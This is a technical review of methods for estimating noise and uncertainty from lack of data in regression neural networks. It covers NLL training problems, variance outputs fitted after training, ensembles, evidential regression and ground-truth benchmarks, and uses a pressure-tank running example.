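Because η₂ must be negative, *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) sets it to −½ exp(f₂), where f₂ is the network's raw second output. The variance is then exp(−f₂), and the mean is η₁ times the variance. For the tank at 120°C, a mean of 134 and a variance of 25 correspond to η₁ = 5.36 and η₂ = −0.02.

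In these terms the NLL is

L = −η₁y − η₂y² − η₁²/(4η₂) − ½ log(−2η₂),

plus a constant, and its gradients are

∂L/∂η₁ = μ − y

∂L/∂η₂ = (μ² + σ²) − y².

When the network outputs η₁ instead of the mean μ, the variance no longer divides the residual in the gradient. Since μ is η₁ times the variance, a given change in η₁ moves μ further where the variance is large. In the valve's temperature band, where the residual is 10 and the variance is 104, a step at the same learning rate moves μ about 10,000 times as far as it would if the network output μ directly. This calculation holds η₂ fixed and ignores the shared weights, so it exaggerates the difference in a real network, but it shows why a large variance no longer blocks learning.

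With natural parameters, the difficulty moves to places where the variance is small. At the peak of the sine wave, η₁ must reach 4,000 to represent a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.0001. This may explain two results. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), natural parameters needed more training steps on a small problem but gave much steadier losses. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) trained networks on noise-free amplitudes from particle physics, and natural parameters had the worst accuracy. The ordinary NLL did best, ahead of squared error. So dividing by the variance can help the network learn the mean even when the targets contain no noise, and training on the NLL does not always produce a poor mean.

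### Why large networks may avoid the problem

Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see this failure. They compared these methods for predicting ten properties of molecules, people's ages from photographs, and the targets of two tabular datasets. Networks trained with the ordinary NLL usually predicted the mean about as well as those trained with squared error. With the NLL, mean absolute error was 4 to 7% larger on four of the molecular energies and about 6% smaller on Californian house prices.

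Jordahn and colleagues suggest that other researchers may have stopped training at the lowest NLL on held-out data. That NLL can rise as the variances collapse, even while the mean is still improving, so stopping there can leave the mean only partly learned. Jordahn and colleagues instead stopped according to the error of the mean, then corrected the variances with a single factor. For one molecular property, this correction improved the ordinary network's NLL from 281 to −1.94. Without it, the network would have seemed to fail, although its mean was fine.

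Early stopping can't explain the sine experiment, which ran for ten million updates and tracked the error of the mean directly. The networks' features are a more likely explanation. Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better with the NLL. Jordahn and colleagues used large modern networks, including one pretrained on millions of photographs, so their features were probably never as flat as those of a small network fitting a sine wave. Their smallest training set had 13,209 examples.

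The slowdown should also depend on the amount of noise. If the sine wave's noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the predicted variances would be about 0.09 in the flat part and 0.01 in the fitted part, so the weights would differ by a factor of 9 instead of 800. The problem should therefore be worst for data with little noise and a complicated signal. The molecular energies are data of this kind, and the ordinary NLL lost some accuracy on them, but Jordahn and colleagues did not vary the noise to test the idea.

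### Erratic results at intermediate training sizes

Small networks on small datasets still have trouble. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on 10 to 2,000 examples, repeating each experiment 50 times with different training sets and random starts. They scored the predicted distributions on test data with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. For a prediction with no spread, this score equals the absolute error.

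More data can make a mean-variance network's score worse before it improves. On simulated robot-arm data, the average score of a single network worsened from 0.62 with 100 examples to 0.83 with 500, then improved to 0.27 with 1,000. The runs also disagreed at 500 examples, where only 14% came within 10% of the average score. On data about bicycle hire in Seoul, the worst point came at 100 examples, where only 6% of the runs came that close. Ensembles of five such networks had similar peaks in the score. Two methods that take their uncertainty from random draws inside the network mostly did not, and there were no such peaks on the synthetic data.

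β-NLL with β = 0.5 made the improvement regular. On the robot-arm data, a smooth decline with training size accounted for 16% of the variation in the spread between runs under the ordinary NLL, and 95% under β-NLL. Keeping the best of ten random starts raised the figure only to 58%, and training four times as long only to 51%. The last result is awkward for the view that longer training is enough.

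Zhan and colleagues plausibly suggest that networks of intermediate size can only just fit all their training targets, which makes the result unusually sensitive to the random start, and that in unlucky runs an inflated variance then stops the mean from recovering. This explanation must be incomplete, though. Judging by the scores, the targets were scaled to a variance of 1. If they were also roughly bell-shaped, a network that predicted the average target everywhere with the right spread would score about 0.56. The average score of 0.83 is worse than that, which means many runs must have had a badly wrong variance, a mean less accurate than a constant prediction, or both.

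Variances that are too small could cause some of the damage. Zhan and colleagues kept all variances above 0.001, but at that value a residual of 0.1 still gives a gradient of 100 for the mean under the NLL, compared with about 3 under β-NLL with β = 0.5. β-NLL weakens the effects of both very small and very large variances, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the damage.

The two 2026 studies tested largely different conditions. Zhan and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes and did not rescale the variances on held-out data, so it is unknown whether the scores would still be erratic under the procedure that worked for Jordahn and colleagues. They tested only one small architecture and one optimiser, and leave open what happens with deeper networks or more data. Jordahn and colleagues did not train on sets of a few hundred examples. Neither study compared the predicted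 variances with a known noise level, so a network with a good score in either could still be counting learnable signal as noise.

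## Estimating noise from a network that has already been trained

An engineer can avoid the slowdown by training a network on squared error, freezing its weights, and then estimating the noise from the errors in its predictions. Nix and Weigend's held-out procedure worked partly this way, but it ended by training the mean and the variance together. Without that last stage, the method also works on a network that someone else has trained, including one too large to retrain.

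Estimating the noise from held-out residuals keeps the variance from collapsing, but these residuals are usually too large because they include the error in the predicted mean. If overfitting has bent the tank network's curve up to 139 at 120°C, 5 above the true mean, new readings there have an average squared residual of 25 + 5² = 50, twice the true noise variance.

### Variance outputs on a frozen network

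Jordahn and colleagues start with a network trained on squared error and freeze it. They run the held-out examples through it and record the values at several layers. For each recorded layer l they then fit a small variance output,

σₗ²(x) = softplus(wₗ · zₗ(x)).

Here zₗ(x) is the list of values at that layer, wₗ is a list of weights, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. The function softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ) turns any number into a positive one. Only wₗ is adjustable, and they choose it by minimising the NLL on the held-out examples with the mean fixed. Finally, they average the Gaussians from the L layers:

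p(y) = (1/L) Σₗ N(y; μ(x), σₗ²(x)).

All these Gaussians have the same mean, so averaging them doesn't change the network's original predictions. The variance of the averaged distribution is the average of their variances, but its tails are heavier than those of a single Gaussian with the same variance. If two layers give variances of 9 and 41 for the hot tank, the average is 25. A reading more than 15 kilopascals from the mean then has a probability of about 1%, compared with 0.3% under the single Gaussian.

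### Results on molecules and other data

The main test used QM9, with 110,000 molecules for training and 10,000 held out. Jordahn and colleagues compared their method with four kinds of jointly trained mean-variance network, whose variances they rescaled by a single factor on the same held-out data. Fitting the variance after training the network gave the best NLL on nine of the ten molecular properties and on predicting ages from photographs. The table shows some of the test results, where lower is better.

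| Target | Best jointly trained network | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisability of a molecule | −1.40 | −1.04 |
| Gap between two electron energy levels | −1.43 | −1.48 |
| Internal energy at absolute zero | −2.98 | −3.46 |
| Free energy | −2.90 | −3.16 |
| Age from photographs | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| Release year of songs | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| House prices in California | 0.434 | 0.519 |

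The gains were largest on the four molecular energies. For internal energy at absolute zero, the predicted probability density at the true value was typically about 60% higher than with the best jointly trained network. For all four energies, the jointly trained networks predicted nearly the same variance for every molecule.

The frozen networks probably did worse than β-NLL on polarisability because their means were less accurate. Their average error was 0.077, against 0.043 for β-NLL, and it varied so much over three runs that at least one run must have trained badly. Once the mean was frozen, its errors could not be corrected. On the house prices, training stopped early, before the networks had fitted the noise. The β-NLL network scored 0.449 there even without the rescaling, so joint training had not caused the collapse that held-out fitting is meant to prevent.

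The method needs few held-out examples. On one of the energies, 200 held-out molecules were enough to beat all the jointly trained networks.

Jordahn and colleagues also applied it to UMA and AllScAIP, two large models that predict the energy of a collection of atoms. Both had been trained on 100 million molecules, so retraining them with a variance output was impractical. With 10,000 held-out molecules, the averaged variance outputs lowered the NLL from 0.290 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.354 to −1.94 for AllScAIP. Both improvements correspond to a probability density about five times higher. Fitting took about one hour on a single processor core, once the layer values were stored. The comparison was only with a single constant variance, which is a weak baseline when some molecules are much harder to predict than others.

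A single variance output that reads all the layers had a worse negative log-likelihood (NLL) than the averaged outputs but was better calibrated on both models. The same trade-off appeared across the 13 smaller targets. The averaged outputs' 90% intervals contained 94.3% of the outcomes, while the single output's contained 89.4% and were nearly 30% narrower. Heavy tails reduce the NLL penalty for an occasional large error, but they also make the intervals too wide.

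The chemistry results don't test whether the method recovers noise, because the calculated targets contain almost no noise. The variance outputs instead learned to predict the size of the networks' own errors well. Discarding the molecules with the largest predicted variance lowered the average error of both large models almost as fast as discarding those with the largest actual errors.

### What a network trained on the mean discards

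Fitting a separate output to each layer also shows which layers hold the information about the variance. The molecular network has three blocks that exchange information between atoms, followed by two layers that turn the result into a prediction. For internal energy at absolute zero, an output on the third block had an NLL of −3.37. An output on the last layer had an NLL of −0.84, and its results varied widely between runs. On most measures, outputs on the last two layers did worst, followed by the output on the first block.

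Jordahn and colleagues explain the weakness of the last layer with an example that has two inputs:

y = ax₁ + bx₂²ε,

where ε is a standard Gaussian random number. The first input sets the mean and the second sets the noise. Take b = 1 and two examples with the same x₁, one with x₂ = 1 and the other with x₂ = 3. They have the same mean, but their noise has standard deviations of 1 and 9. Under squared error, a network gains nothing by telling them apart, so its last layer may give both the same values. Any variance output on that layer, however complicated, must then return the same number for both. If the two kinds of example are equally common, the best number is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, which is wrong for each of them. This loss of information is called representation collapse. In the tank, x₂ could be the age of the sensor, which a faithful network can lose in the same way.

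Each layer is calculated from the one before it, so information that one layer discards can't reappear later. The earliest layer therefore has at least as much information as any later one, but a linear variance output can't always use it. A linear output depends on one weighted sum and can only rise, or only fall, as that sum grows. In the example, the noise grows as x₂ moves away from zero in either direction, so a linear output calculated from x₂ alone can match the growth on one side at most. If a later layer has one unit that responds to positive x₂ and another that responds to negative x₂, their sum is |x₂|, which a linear output can use to match the noise on both sides. Middle layers often work best, presumably because they have processed the inputs enough without discarding too much information.

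To find out whether the last layer had lost the information or still held it in a form that a weighted sum couldn't extract, the researchers replaced the linear output with a small neural network. With well-chosen regularisation, this closed the gap to the best middle layer on ten of the 13 targets and part of the gap on another. The results looked like true collapse, where the information is lost, only for one molecular energy and for ages from photographs. So the last layer usually still held the information. The small network was impractical as a remedy, though, because it failed badly when the regularisation was wrong. The advantage of middle layers also isn't universal, since every layer of AllScAIP worked about equally well.

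Binary classifiers have some protection against collapse. Their probability comes from one output, which is zero on the boundary between the classes. If that output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, its absolute value is at most 1 half a unit from the boundary, so the probability must lie between 0.27 and 0.73. A smooth classifier therefore cannot give confident predictions near the boundary. In a mean-variance network, a smooth mean does not limit the variance in this way. Some methods, such as spectral normalisation, preserve distances between inputs from layer to layer, but they have to be built into the network before training.

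### A second network that estimates the error

Instead of reading the variance from the first network's layers, one can give the job to a separate network with its own access to the inputs. Gurevich and Stuke (2018), in *Pairing an arbitrary regressor with an artificial neural network estimating aleatoric uncertainty*, did this for regression networks with any positive training loss. They trained both networks at once, using the combined loss

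ℓ · f(z) + λg(z).

Here ℓ is the regression network's loss on an example, and z is the second network's output, which is large where predictions are reliable. The function f rises with z, g falls with z, and λ is a positive constant. With f(z) = z and g(z) = −log z, the best z is λ divided by the average loss at that input, so λ/z estimates the average loss. For squared error at 120°C with λ = 1, the best z is 0.04, which gives a variance of 25. For absolute error, λ/z estimates the average absolute error. The formula also holds when the regression network's weights are fixed, so one could fit the second network after training the first.

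With squared error and λ = 1, this loss is twice the Gaussian NLL. Another choice, f(z) = −log(1 − z), lets λ control how much the noisy regions count when the regression network trains. If the average losses are 1 at 20°C and 25 at 120°C, a cool reading gets about 18 times the weight of a hot one at λ = 1, but only about three times the weight at λ = 100. A small λ helps the network fit the clean regions closely. But Gurevich and Stuke treat a region as noisy whenever the regression network's current loss there is high, so a part of the curve that the network hasn't learned yet also loses weight. Seitzer and colleagues found the same problem with the ordinary NLL.

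### Removing the mean network's own error

In all these methods, errors in the predicted mean inflate the noise estimate. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, tried to remove the excess by cleaning the training targets. They keep the trained mean fixed, give each example its own noise guess eᵢ, and use a function s(x) for the noise level. They subtract eᵢs(xᵢ) from each target, then adjust the guesses, the noise level and an additional variance so that the cleaned targets have a high likelihood under the trained mean.

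After each update, the method shifts and rescales the guesses to have mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise it could double every guess and halve s(x) without changing the cleaned targets, so the size of s(x) would be arbitrary. When the noise depends on the input, the method rescales the guesses separately within segments of the data.

For constant noise, Zhang and colleagues derived the optimal new estimate, which is the average squared residual minus the square of the average residual. If the tank network's mean is 3 kilopascals too low everywhere, the average squared residual is 34, and subtracting 3² leaves the correct 25. But if the mean is 3 too low at half the temperatures and 3 too high at the other half, the average residual is zero and the estimate stays at 34. So in theory the method removes only an error that is the same everywhere.

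Two experiments tested the method by adding known noise to data. The first added noise to a curve and used 1,000 training examples, with a Bayesian neural network to predict the mean. The second added noise to the depth labels of indoor photographs and used a large pretrained model.

| Task | True noise variance | Standard estimate | Denoised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.12 |
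| Curve | 2 | 4.02 | 2.54 |
| Curve | 8 | 10.35 | 9.03 |
| Depth in photographs | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| Depth in photographs | 0.25 | 0.344 | 0.281 |
| Depth in photographs | 1 | 1.093 | 1.056 |

The standard estimates for depth are all about 0.094 too high. The formula predicts this constant excess because the same pretrained model makes the same errors however much noise the researchers add. The denoised estimates are better, but their excess grows from 0.011 to 0.056 as the noise grows, whereas the theory predicts the same excess each time. A well-trained network should also have an average residual close to zero, which leaves the method little to remove. Some of the improvement therefore probably depends on how the optimisation runs and may not carry over to other settings.

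With input-dependent noise, the denoised estimate was closer to the truth in seven of eight comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs. The method can't determine how much of the noise is in the inputs and how much is in the targets. If y = x and both are measured with a noise variance of 2, any two variance estimates that add up to 4 fit equally well. Stirn and colleagues had removed the same kind of excess more directly, by subtracting the variance learned from clean images, but few datasets include a clean copy of the data.

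### Training the mean, variance and Bayesian networks in turn

A better mean also reduces the excess. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yi and Bessa, 2026; an earlier section mentioned the 2025 version) uses the estimated noise to improve the mean, then uses the improved mean to estimate the noise again. The method first trains an ordinary mean network on squared error. It then holds the mean fixed and trains a separate variance network on the squared residuals. Next, it holds the noise variance fixed and trains a Bayesian neural network, starting from the mean network's weights. The Bayesian network gives less weight to noisy examples, and the spread of its predictions measures the uncertainty due to limited data. The last two steps can be repeated, and the method keeps the round with the highest marginal likelihood. One repetition was enough on every dataset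 Yi and Bessa tried.

The variance network uses a loss based on the Gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities. If the noise is Gaussian with variance v and the mean is correct, the squared residual r follows a Gamma distribution with shape ½ and rate 1/(2v), whose average is v. At 120°C the rate is 0.02 and the average is 0.5/0.02 = 25. The network outputs the shape α and the rate λ for each input, and trains on

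log Γ(α) − α log λ − (α − 1) log r + λr,

where Γ is the gamma function. The noise estimate is α/λ. With α fixed at ½, this loss is the ordinary Gaussian NLL with a fixed mean, apart from terms that don't affect training. Any advantage must therefore come from letting the shape vary and from having the network output a rate instead of a variance.

Yi and Bessa tested the method on simulations of how materials deform under changing loads, where they knew the true noise. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true noise distributions, which is how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. They compared three options for the variance step, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. With 50 training sequences, the distance was 0.021 for the Gamma loss, 0.036 for natural parameters and 0.043 for β-NLL. With 1,000 sequences, the distances fell to 0.0067,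 0.0099 and 0.0104.

The whole method recovered the noise about as well as the best jointly trained network, which used β-NLL with β = 0.5. Its main advantages were a mean about as accurate as that from squared-error training and an estimate of the lack of data.

A harder test used photographs of faces, each with age guesses from many people, so that the spread of the guesses gave the true noise. The estimated noise was at a distance of 13.5 from the true noise, compared with 18.6 for a jointly trained β-NLL network. However, intervals meant to contain 95% of the outcomes contained only 55%. On images unlike the training data, the noise estimate rose along with the estimate of uncertainty from lack of data, although only the second should have risen.

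Yi and Bessa's method trains the variance network on the same examples as the mean network. The method is meant to correct noise estimates that are too high, but if the mean network has fitted the noise, the estimates will be too low instead. Yi and Bessa rely on regularisation to prevent this, while Jordahn and colleagues use held-out data.

### Which inputs drive the predicted noise

An engineer may want to know why a noise estimate is high. Feature-attribution methods divide a network's output among its inputs, and people usually apply them to the predicted mean. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues instead applied them to the variance output of a mean-variance network in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025). To add that output to an existing network, they add a second set of weights to its final layer and continue training on the NLL.

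One of the methods, SHAP, approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose the network predicts a variance of 9 for a tank at an average temperature with a sensor of average age. Changing the temperature to 120°C raises the variance to 21, changing to an old sensor raises it to 11, and changing both raises it to 25. Temperature adds 12 if it changes first and 14 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 13. The sensor's age adds 2 or 4, so its share is 3. The shares add up to the whole increase of 16. Integrated gradients adds up the output's slopes along a straight path from a reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the layers, dividing it according to each unit's contribution.

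Iversen and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with 75 inputs, of which 70 set the mean and five set the noise. When attributions were averaged over 200 random test examples, SHAP and integrated gradients always ranked the five noise inputs highest, and layer-wise relevance propagation nearly always did. SHAP assigned 54% of its total attribution to those five, compared with about 7% if it had spread the attribution evenly, and the other 46% to inputs that had no effect on the noise. The methods were less accurate on individual examples. SHAP's top five inputs for a single example included 70% of the true noise inputs on average, and those of the other two methods included about 40%.

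They also built images containing two handwritten digits, a white one that set the mean of the target and a grey one that set its standard deviation. Layer-wise relevance propagation was not the best method on the table of 75 inputs, but it was the best on these images, placing 94% of its attribution on the grey digit. SHAP placed 54% there, and integrated gradients placed 38% there and the other 62% on the white digit.

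One test for real data, where nobody knows which inputs drive the noise, is to scramble the three inputs with the highest attributions and measure how much the correlation between predicted variance and squared residuals falls. On aircraft-control data, it fell by 0.17 when the inputs were chosen using SHAP. On data for 1,599 red wines, it hardly changed for any attribution method, so the attributions there had little support.

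An attribution explains the network's variance output, which may not match the noise. If a network hasn't learned the drop in pressure caused by the tank's relief valve, its variance is high between 70 and 75°C, and SHAP will correctly attribute that variance to temperature. The engineer might then look for a fault in the sensor. Representation collapse can cause the opposite error. If a frozen network has discarded the sensor's age, a variance output on its last layer can't depend on age, so every attribution method will give age a share of about zero, even if old sensors are the main source of the noise.

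## Telling noise apart from lack of data

A variance output is meant to estimate only the noise. An engineer who wants to know whether more readings would improve a prediction also needs an estimate of the uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Engineers usually get this estimate by producing several predictions for the same input and measuring how much they disagree.

### Dividing the total variance

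Suppose five mean-variance networks, trained separately, predict means of 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10 for the same input, each with a variance of 4. We can combine them by picking one network at random and drawing a target y from its Gaussian. Then y varies because of both the choice of network and the draw itself.

A variance is the average square minus the square of the average. If network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², the average of y² over its draws is σₘ² + μₘ². Write avg for the average over the networks and μ̄ for the average of their means. Then

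Var(y) = avg(σₘ²) + avg(μₘ²) − μ̄²

= avg(σₘ²) + avg((μₘ − μ̄)²).

This is the law of total variance. The first term, the average predicted variance, estimates the noise. The second, the variance of the predicted means, or disagreement, estimates the lack of data. In the example, the noise estimate is 4. The average of μₘ² is 100.4 and μ̄² is 100, so the disagreement is 0.4 and the total is 4.4. The variances add up, but the standard deviations (2, 0.63 and 2.10) do not.

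The law holds exactly for any set of predictions, good or bad, so it can't show whether the two terms match the true noise and the true lack of data. The disagreement is also a rough estimate when there are few networks. If the networks' means follow a bell curve, a variance calculated from five of them is typically off by about 70%.

### A bias that all the networks share

Suppose the true average target at this input is 13 and the true noise variance is 4. All five means are too low, perhaps because the same penalty on the weights flattened every curve. The disagreement is still 0.4, because it measures how far the means are from each other, not how far they are from the true average.

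The effect on the noise estimate depends on how much training data is nearby. If there is plenty, each network's best variance is 4 plus its own squared error, which gives 20, 13, 8, 13 and 13. The ensemble averages these to estimate the noise at 13.4, so it counts the bias as noise. If there are no examples nearby, nothing pushes the variances up, so they may stay at 4, leaving the bias out of both terms. In that case, the combined prediction of 10 would have an average squared error of 13 on new targets, about three times the predicted total of 4.4.

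Held-out data near this input would reveal the missing bias, but not a bias counted as noise. When the bias is counted as noise, the predicted total variance is 13.8 and the observed squared error is 13, so the ensemble looks well calibrated. Repeated readings at exactly the same input would expose the mistake, because they would scatter around a mean of 13 with a variance of only 4.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, showed the first kind of error on a curve with known noise. The curve ripples quickly near x = 0, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy near x = 1. An ensemble smoothed over the ripples, and its members estimated high noise there and disagreed little. They should have done the reverse, because the signal there is difficult and the data are clean. The networks were flexible enough in principle to fit the ripples, and Jiménez and colleagues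 attribute the failure to regularisation and limited data. They found the same overestimate of noise with other methods, and recommend treating disagreement as a lower limit on the uncertainty that could be removed.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017. Every network in a deep ensemble trains on the same data but starts from different random weights. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), deep ensembles outperform approximate Bayesian methods on several benchmarks, though their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated.

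When every network trains on the same data, their disagreement doesn't include the variation that would come from collecting different data. For example, a model might fit only the average of ten readings of the tank at 120°C, where the noise variance is 25. Five copies trained on those readings reach the same average from any starting point, so they don't disagree at all. But the averages of different sets of ten readings would have a variance of 25/10 = 2.5. Bootstrapping recovers most of this variance by training each copy on ten readings drawn from the original ten with replacement. The copies' averages then have a variance of about 2.25.

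Real networks also differ because of their random starts, so Jiménez and colleagues measured the effects of both the data and the random starts. They drew 20 fresh datasets from the known curve and trained ten networks on each. The variance over all 200 networks includes both effects. A deep ensemble of ten captured only the part from the random starts. Bootstrapped ensembles and every other method tested still fell short of the full variance.

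Dropout produces disagreement with less computation. Each training step switches off a random share of the hidden units to discourage overfitting. If the random switching stays on when the network makes predictions, each run gives a different output. How much the outputs differ depends on the share of units switched off, which the designer chooses. Suppose 100 units each contribute 1 to an output of 100, and each is off with a probability of 0.1. The remaining units are scaled up to keep the average at 100. The output then has a variance of about 11, and training on a million readings would not reduce it unless training also changed how much each unit contributes.

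Bayesian neural networks take the disagreement from draws of the weights, and the amount of data enters directly. The tank's average pressure at 120°C makes a simple case. If the prior variance of that average is s² and there are n readings with noise variance v, its variance after the readings is

1/(1/s² + n/v).

With s² = 100 and v = 25, the variance from lack of data is 2.4 after ten readings and 0.025 after 1,000, while the noise variance stays at 25. Doing this for a whole network requires approximating the distribution of its weights. Jiménez and colleagues note that common approximations, including the Laplace method, often describe the weights around only one solution, whereas ensembles can find several. If a network also takes random inputs to represent noise, the noise term comes from runs with the weights held fixed.

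The disagreement also depends on the type of model. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* gives the example of fitting two data points. Only one straight line passes through both, so the uncertainty about the line is zero, even if the true relationship is curved. Infinitely many parabolas pass through them, so the uncertainty about the parabola is infinite.

Young argues that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure more than the lack of data. In one experiment, eight networks trained on many simulated versions of the earlier coin example, in which no data point shows how the hidden bit affects the label at input 1. With enough training, all eight learned the same sensible prediction for that input, a probability of one half. Their disagreement, measured by entropy, fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty from lack of data stayed at 0.368.

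The opposite error occurs in linear models with more weights than examples. Training doesn't change the starting weights in directions that the data don't constrain, so the models keep their initial differences in those directions. Doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the disagreement, even with the same data. Young's proofs cover these two extremes. Ordinary ensembles, which train for a limited time on one dataset, fall between them.

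### Evidential regression

Evidential regression asks one network for both estimates in a single run. Amini and colleagues proposed it in 2020. Instead of a mean and a variance, the network predicts a distribution over possible means and variances, using four outputs called γ, ν, α and β. The unknown variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution set by α and β. Given σ², the unknown mean follows a Gaussian centred on γ with variance σ²/ν. A large ν means that the network has strong evidence about the mean, as if it had seen ν readings at that input. The two estimates are

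noise = β/(α − 1)

lack of data = β/(ν(α − 1)).

With α = 3, β = 8 and ν = 10, they are 4 and 0.4, the same as for the ensemble of five.

The training data contain only targets, so the loss has to average over all possible means and variances. This average is a Student's t-distribution centred on γ with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared scale of β(1 + ν)/(αν), which is 2.93 in the example. Changing β to 0.8 and ν to 0.1 leaves the squared scale at 2.93, so the predicted distribution and its likelihood stay the same. But the noise estimate becomes 0.4 and the estimate of lack of data becomes 4. The likelihood of the targets therefore can't determine how to divide the total uncertainty between noise and lack of data.

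Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, summarise this objection, which Jürgens and colleagues had established in 2024, and a second one that Meinert and colleagues had raised in 2023. The original loss includes a penalty,

λ|y − γ|(2ν + α),

which discourages strong evidence where predictions are wrong. Noise makes predictions miss even when γ is exactly right. Under Gaussian noise the average miss is about 0.8σ, so the penalty pushes ν down five times as hard at 120°C, where σ is 5, as at 20°C, where it is 1. A lower ν raises the estimate of lack of data, so noisy regions can seem short of data however many readings they contain.

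Meinert and colleagues instead estimated the noise from the width of the t-distribution. The likelihood determines that width, which should match the noise when there is plenty of data.

### DeepUQ and later tests with added noise

In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) tested ensembles of ten networks, and evidential regression with the changes by Meinert and colleagues, by adding known noise to clean data. The data were points on straight lines and simulated images of galaxies. For the images, the target was the sum of the pixel values. The noise in the target had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. In half of the experiments, they added noise to the inputs instead and calculated its effect on the target. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, independent errors in the 1,024 pixels make the error in the sum 32 times as large as the error in one pixel.

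Both methods gave higher noise estimates when there was more noise. The estimates counted as accurate if the true value was within one standard deviation of the average estimate, calculated over the test examples. Only seven of the 12 ensemble experiments and two of the 12 evidential ones met this test. Most of the evidential networks overestimated low noise and underestimated medium and high noise. Both methods did worst on images with noisy pixels.

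A method whose estimates vary widely can pass this test more easily than one that is steady and only slightly wrong. The experiments also used only constant Gaussian noise and did not check the estimate of uncertainty from lack of data.

Later work on simulated physics data was more encouraging. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* added noise to the training amplitudes in a limited region or left a gap there. The uncertainty estimates from Bayesian networks, ensembles and evidential regression all identified the affected region. However, finding a region is easier than measuring its noise.

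### A benchmark with known answers

Wizgall and colleagues built the first large test that knows the true answer for lack of data as well as noise. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, such as the chemical measurements of white wines, and replaced the targets with synthetic ones. For each task, they

1. chose a prior, which is a distribution over possible functions,
2. drew one function from it to be the true signal,
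3. added noise with a known variance at every input, and
4. used the training data to work out which functions from the same prior remained plausible, and kept 1,000 draws of them.

Since the prior in step 4 also generated the signal, the spread of these functions is the correct spread given the data. Wizgall and colleagues used three priors, based on Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small neural networks. They combined these with four patterns of noise (constant, rising, two separate bumps or a sudden jump) and two ways of choosing the training inputs, which either covered the whole range or left out the outermost fifth. That makes 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, each repeated ten times.

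A method's true uncertainty from lack of data at an input is the variance of the plausible functions there plus the squared distance between the method's prediction and the average of those functions. If the plausible functions average 13 with a variance of 0.4 and an ensemble predicts 10, this uncertainty is 0.4 + (13 − 10)² = 9.4. It includes the bias that the ensemble's members share, which disagreement among the members does not measure.

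They tested 17 methods, including linear models, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks, and scored each by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method puts the inputs in the same order as the true values and about 0 if its order is unrelated to them. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise and from 0.16 to 0.69 for lack of data, so lack of data was harder to estimate. Every method tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than the full value, which also includes the prediction's own error. This fits the argument by Jiménez and colleagues about bias.

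Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best on both measures. One of them, SNGP-Het, puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network's features. The two worst methods were evidential regression and DEUP. DEUP predicts the squared error at each input and subtracts a single constant for the noise. Because the noise varied with the input in three of the four patterns, some of this variation must have ended up in DEUP's estimate of the uncertainty from lack of data.

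The ranking of the methods hardly changed with the noise pattern or the choice of training inputs, and changed a little more with the prior. Tree methods, for example, ranked about four places higher when the true function came from trees. The benchmark uses tables with at most 21 inputs and fewer than 5,000 training examples, which suits Gaussian processes. The ranking may therefore not carry over to images or to very large networks. Rank correlation also ignores scale, so a method that reports ten times the true noise everywhere gets a perfect score, whereas Nevin and colleagues would have marked it as wrong.

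Many studies judge estimates of lack of data by whether they are higher for unfamiliar inputs. To check this approach, Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and measured how well their estimates picked out red wines. With all the wines included, the methods ranked much as they did in the benchmark, but distance from the training data alone did as well as the best methods. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the two rankings no longer agreed. Ensembles now did best, but they ranked a random red wine above a random white one only about 67% of the time, and the benchmark's two best methods did little better than chance. The test used one pair of datasets with 134 wines of each colour, but it shows that success at spotting unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee a good estimate of lack of data.

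### Why the two estimates should be correlated

Noise and uncertainty from lack of data are correlated, because a noisy reading carries less information about the signal. In the formula for the tank's average pressure, ten readings leave the estimate with a variance of 0.1 if the noise variance is 1 and 2.4 if it is 25. Earlier studies used correlation between a method's two estimates as evidence of entanglement, but the estimates can rise and fall together even when the method has separated them correctly.

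In the benchmark, the rank correlation between the true noise and the variance of the plausible functions averaged 0.42. Wizgall and colleagues therefore define excess entanglement as the correlation between a method's two estimates minus the correlation between the true quantities. A positive value means the estimates are more strongly correlated than the true quantities are.

| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Excess, truth = spread of plausible functions | Excess, truth = spread plus prediction error |
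|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Deep ensemble, natural-parameter outputs | 0.53 | +0.11 | +0.26 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Boosted trees with evidential outputs | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

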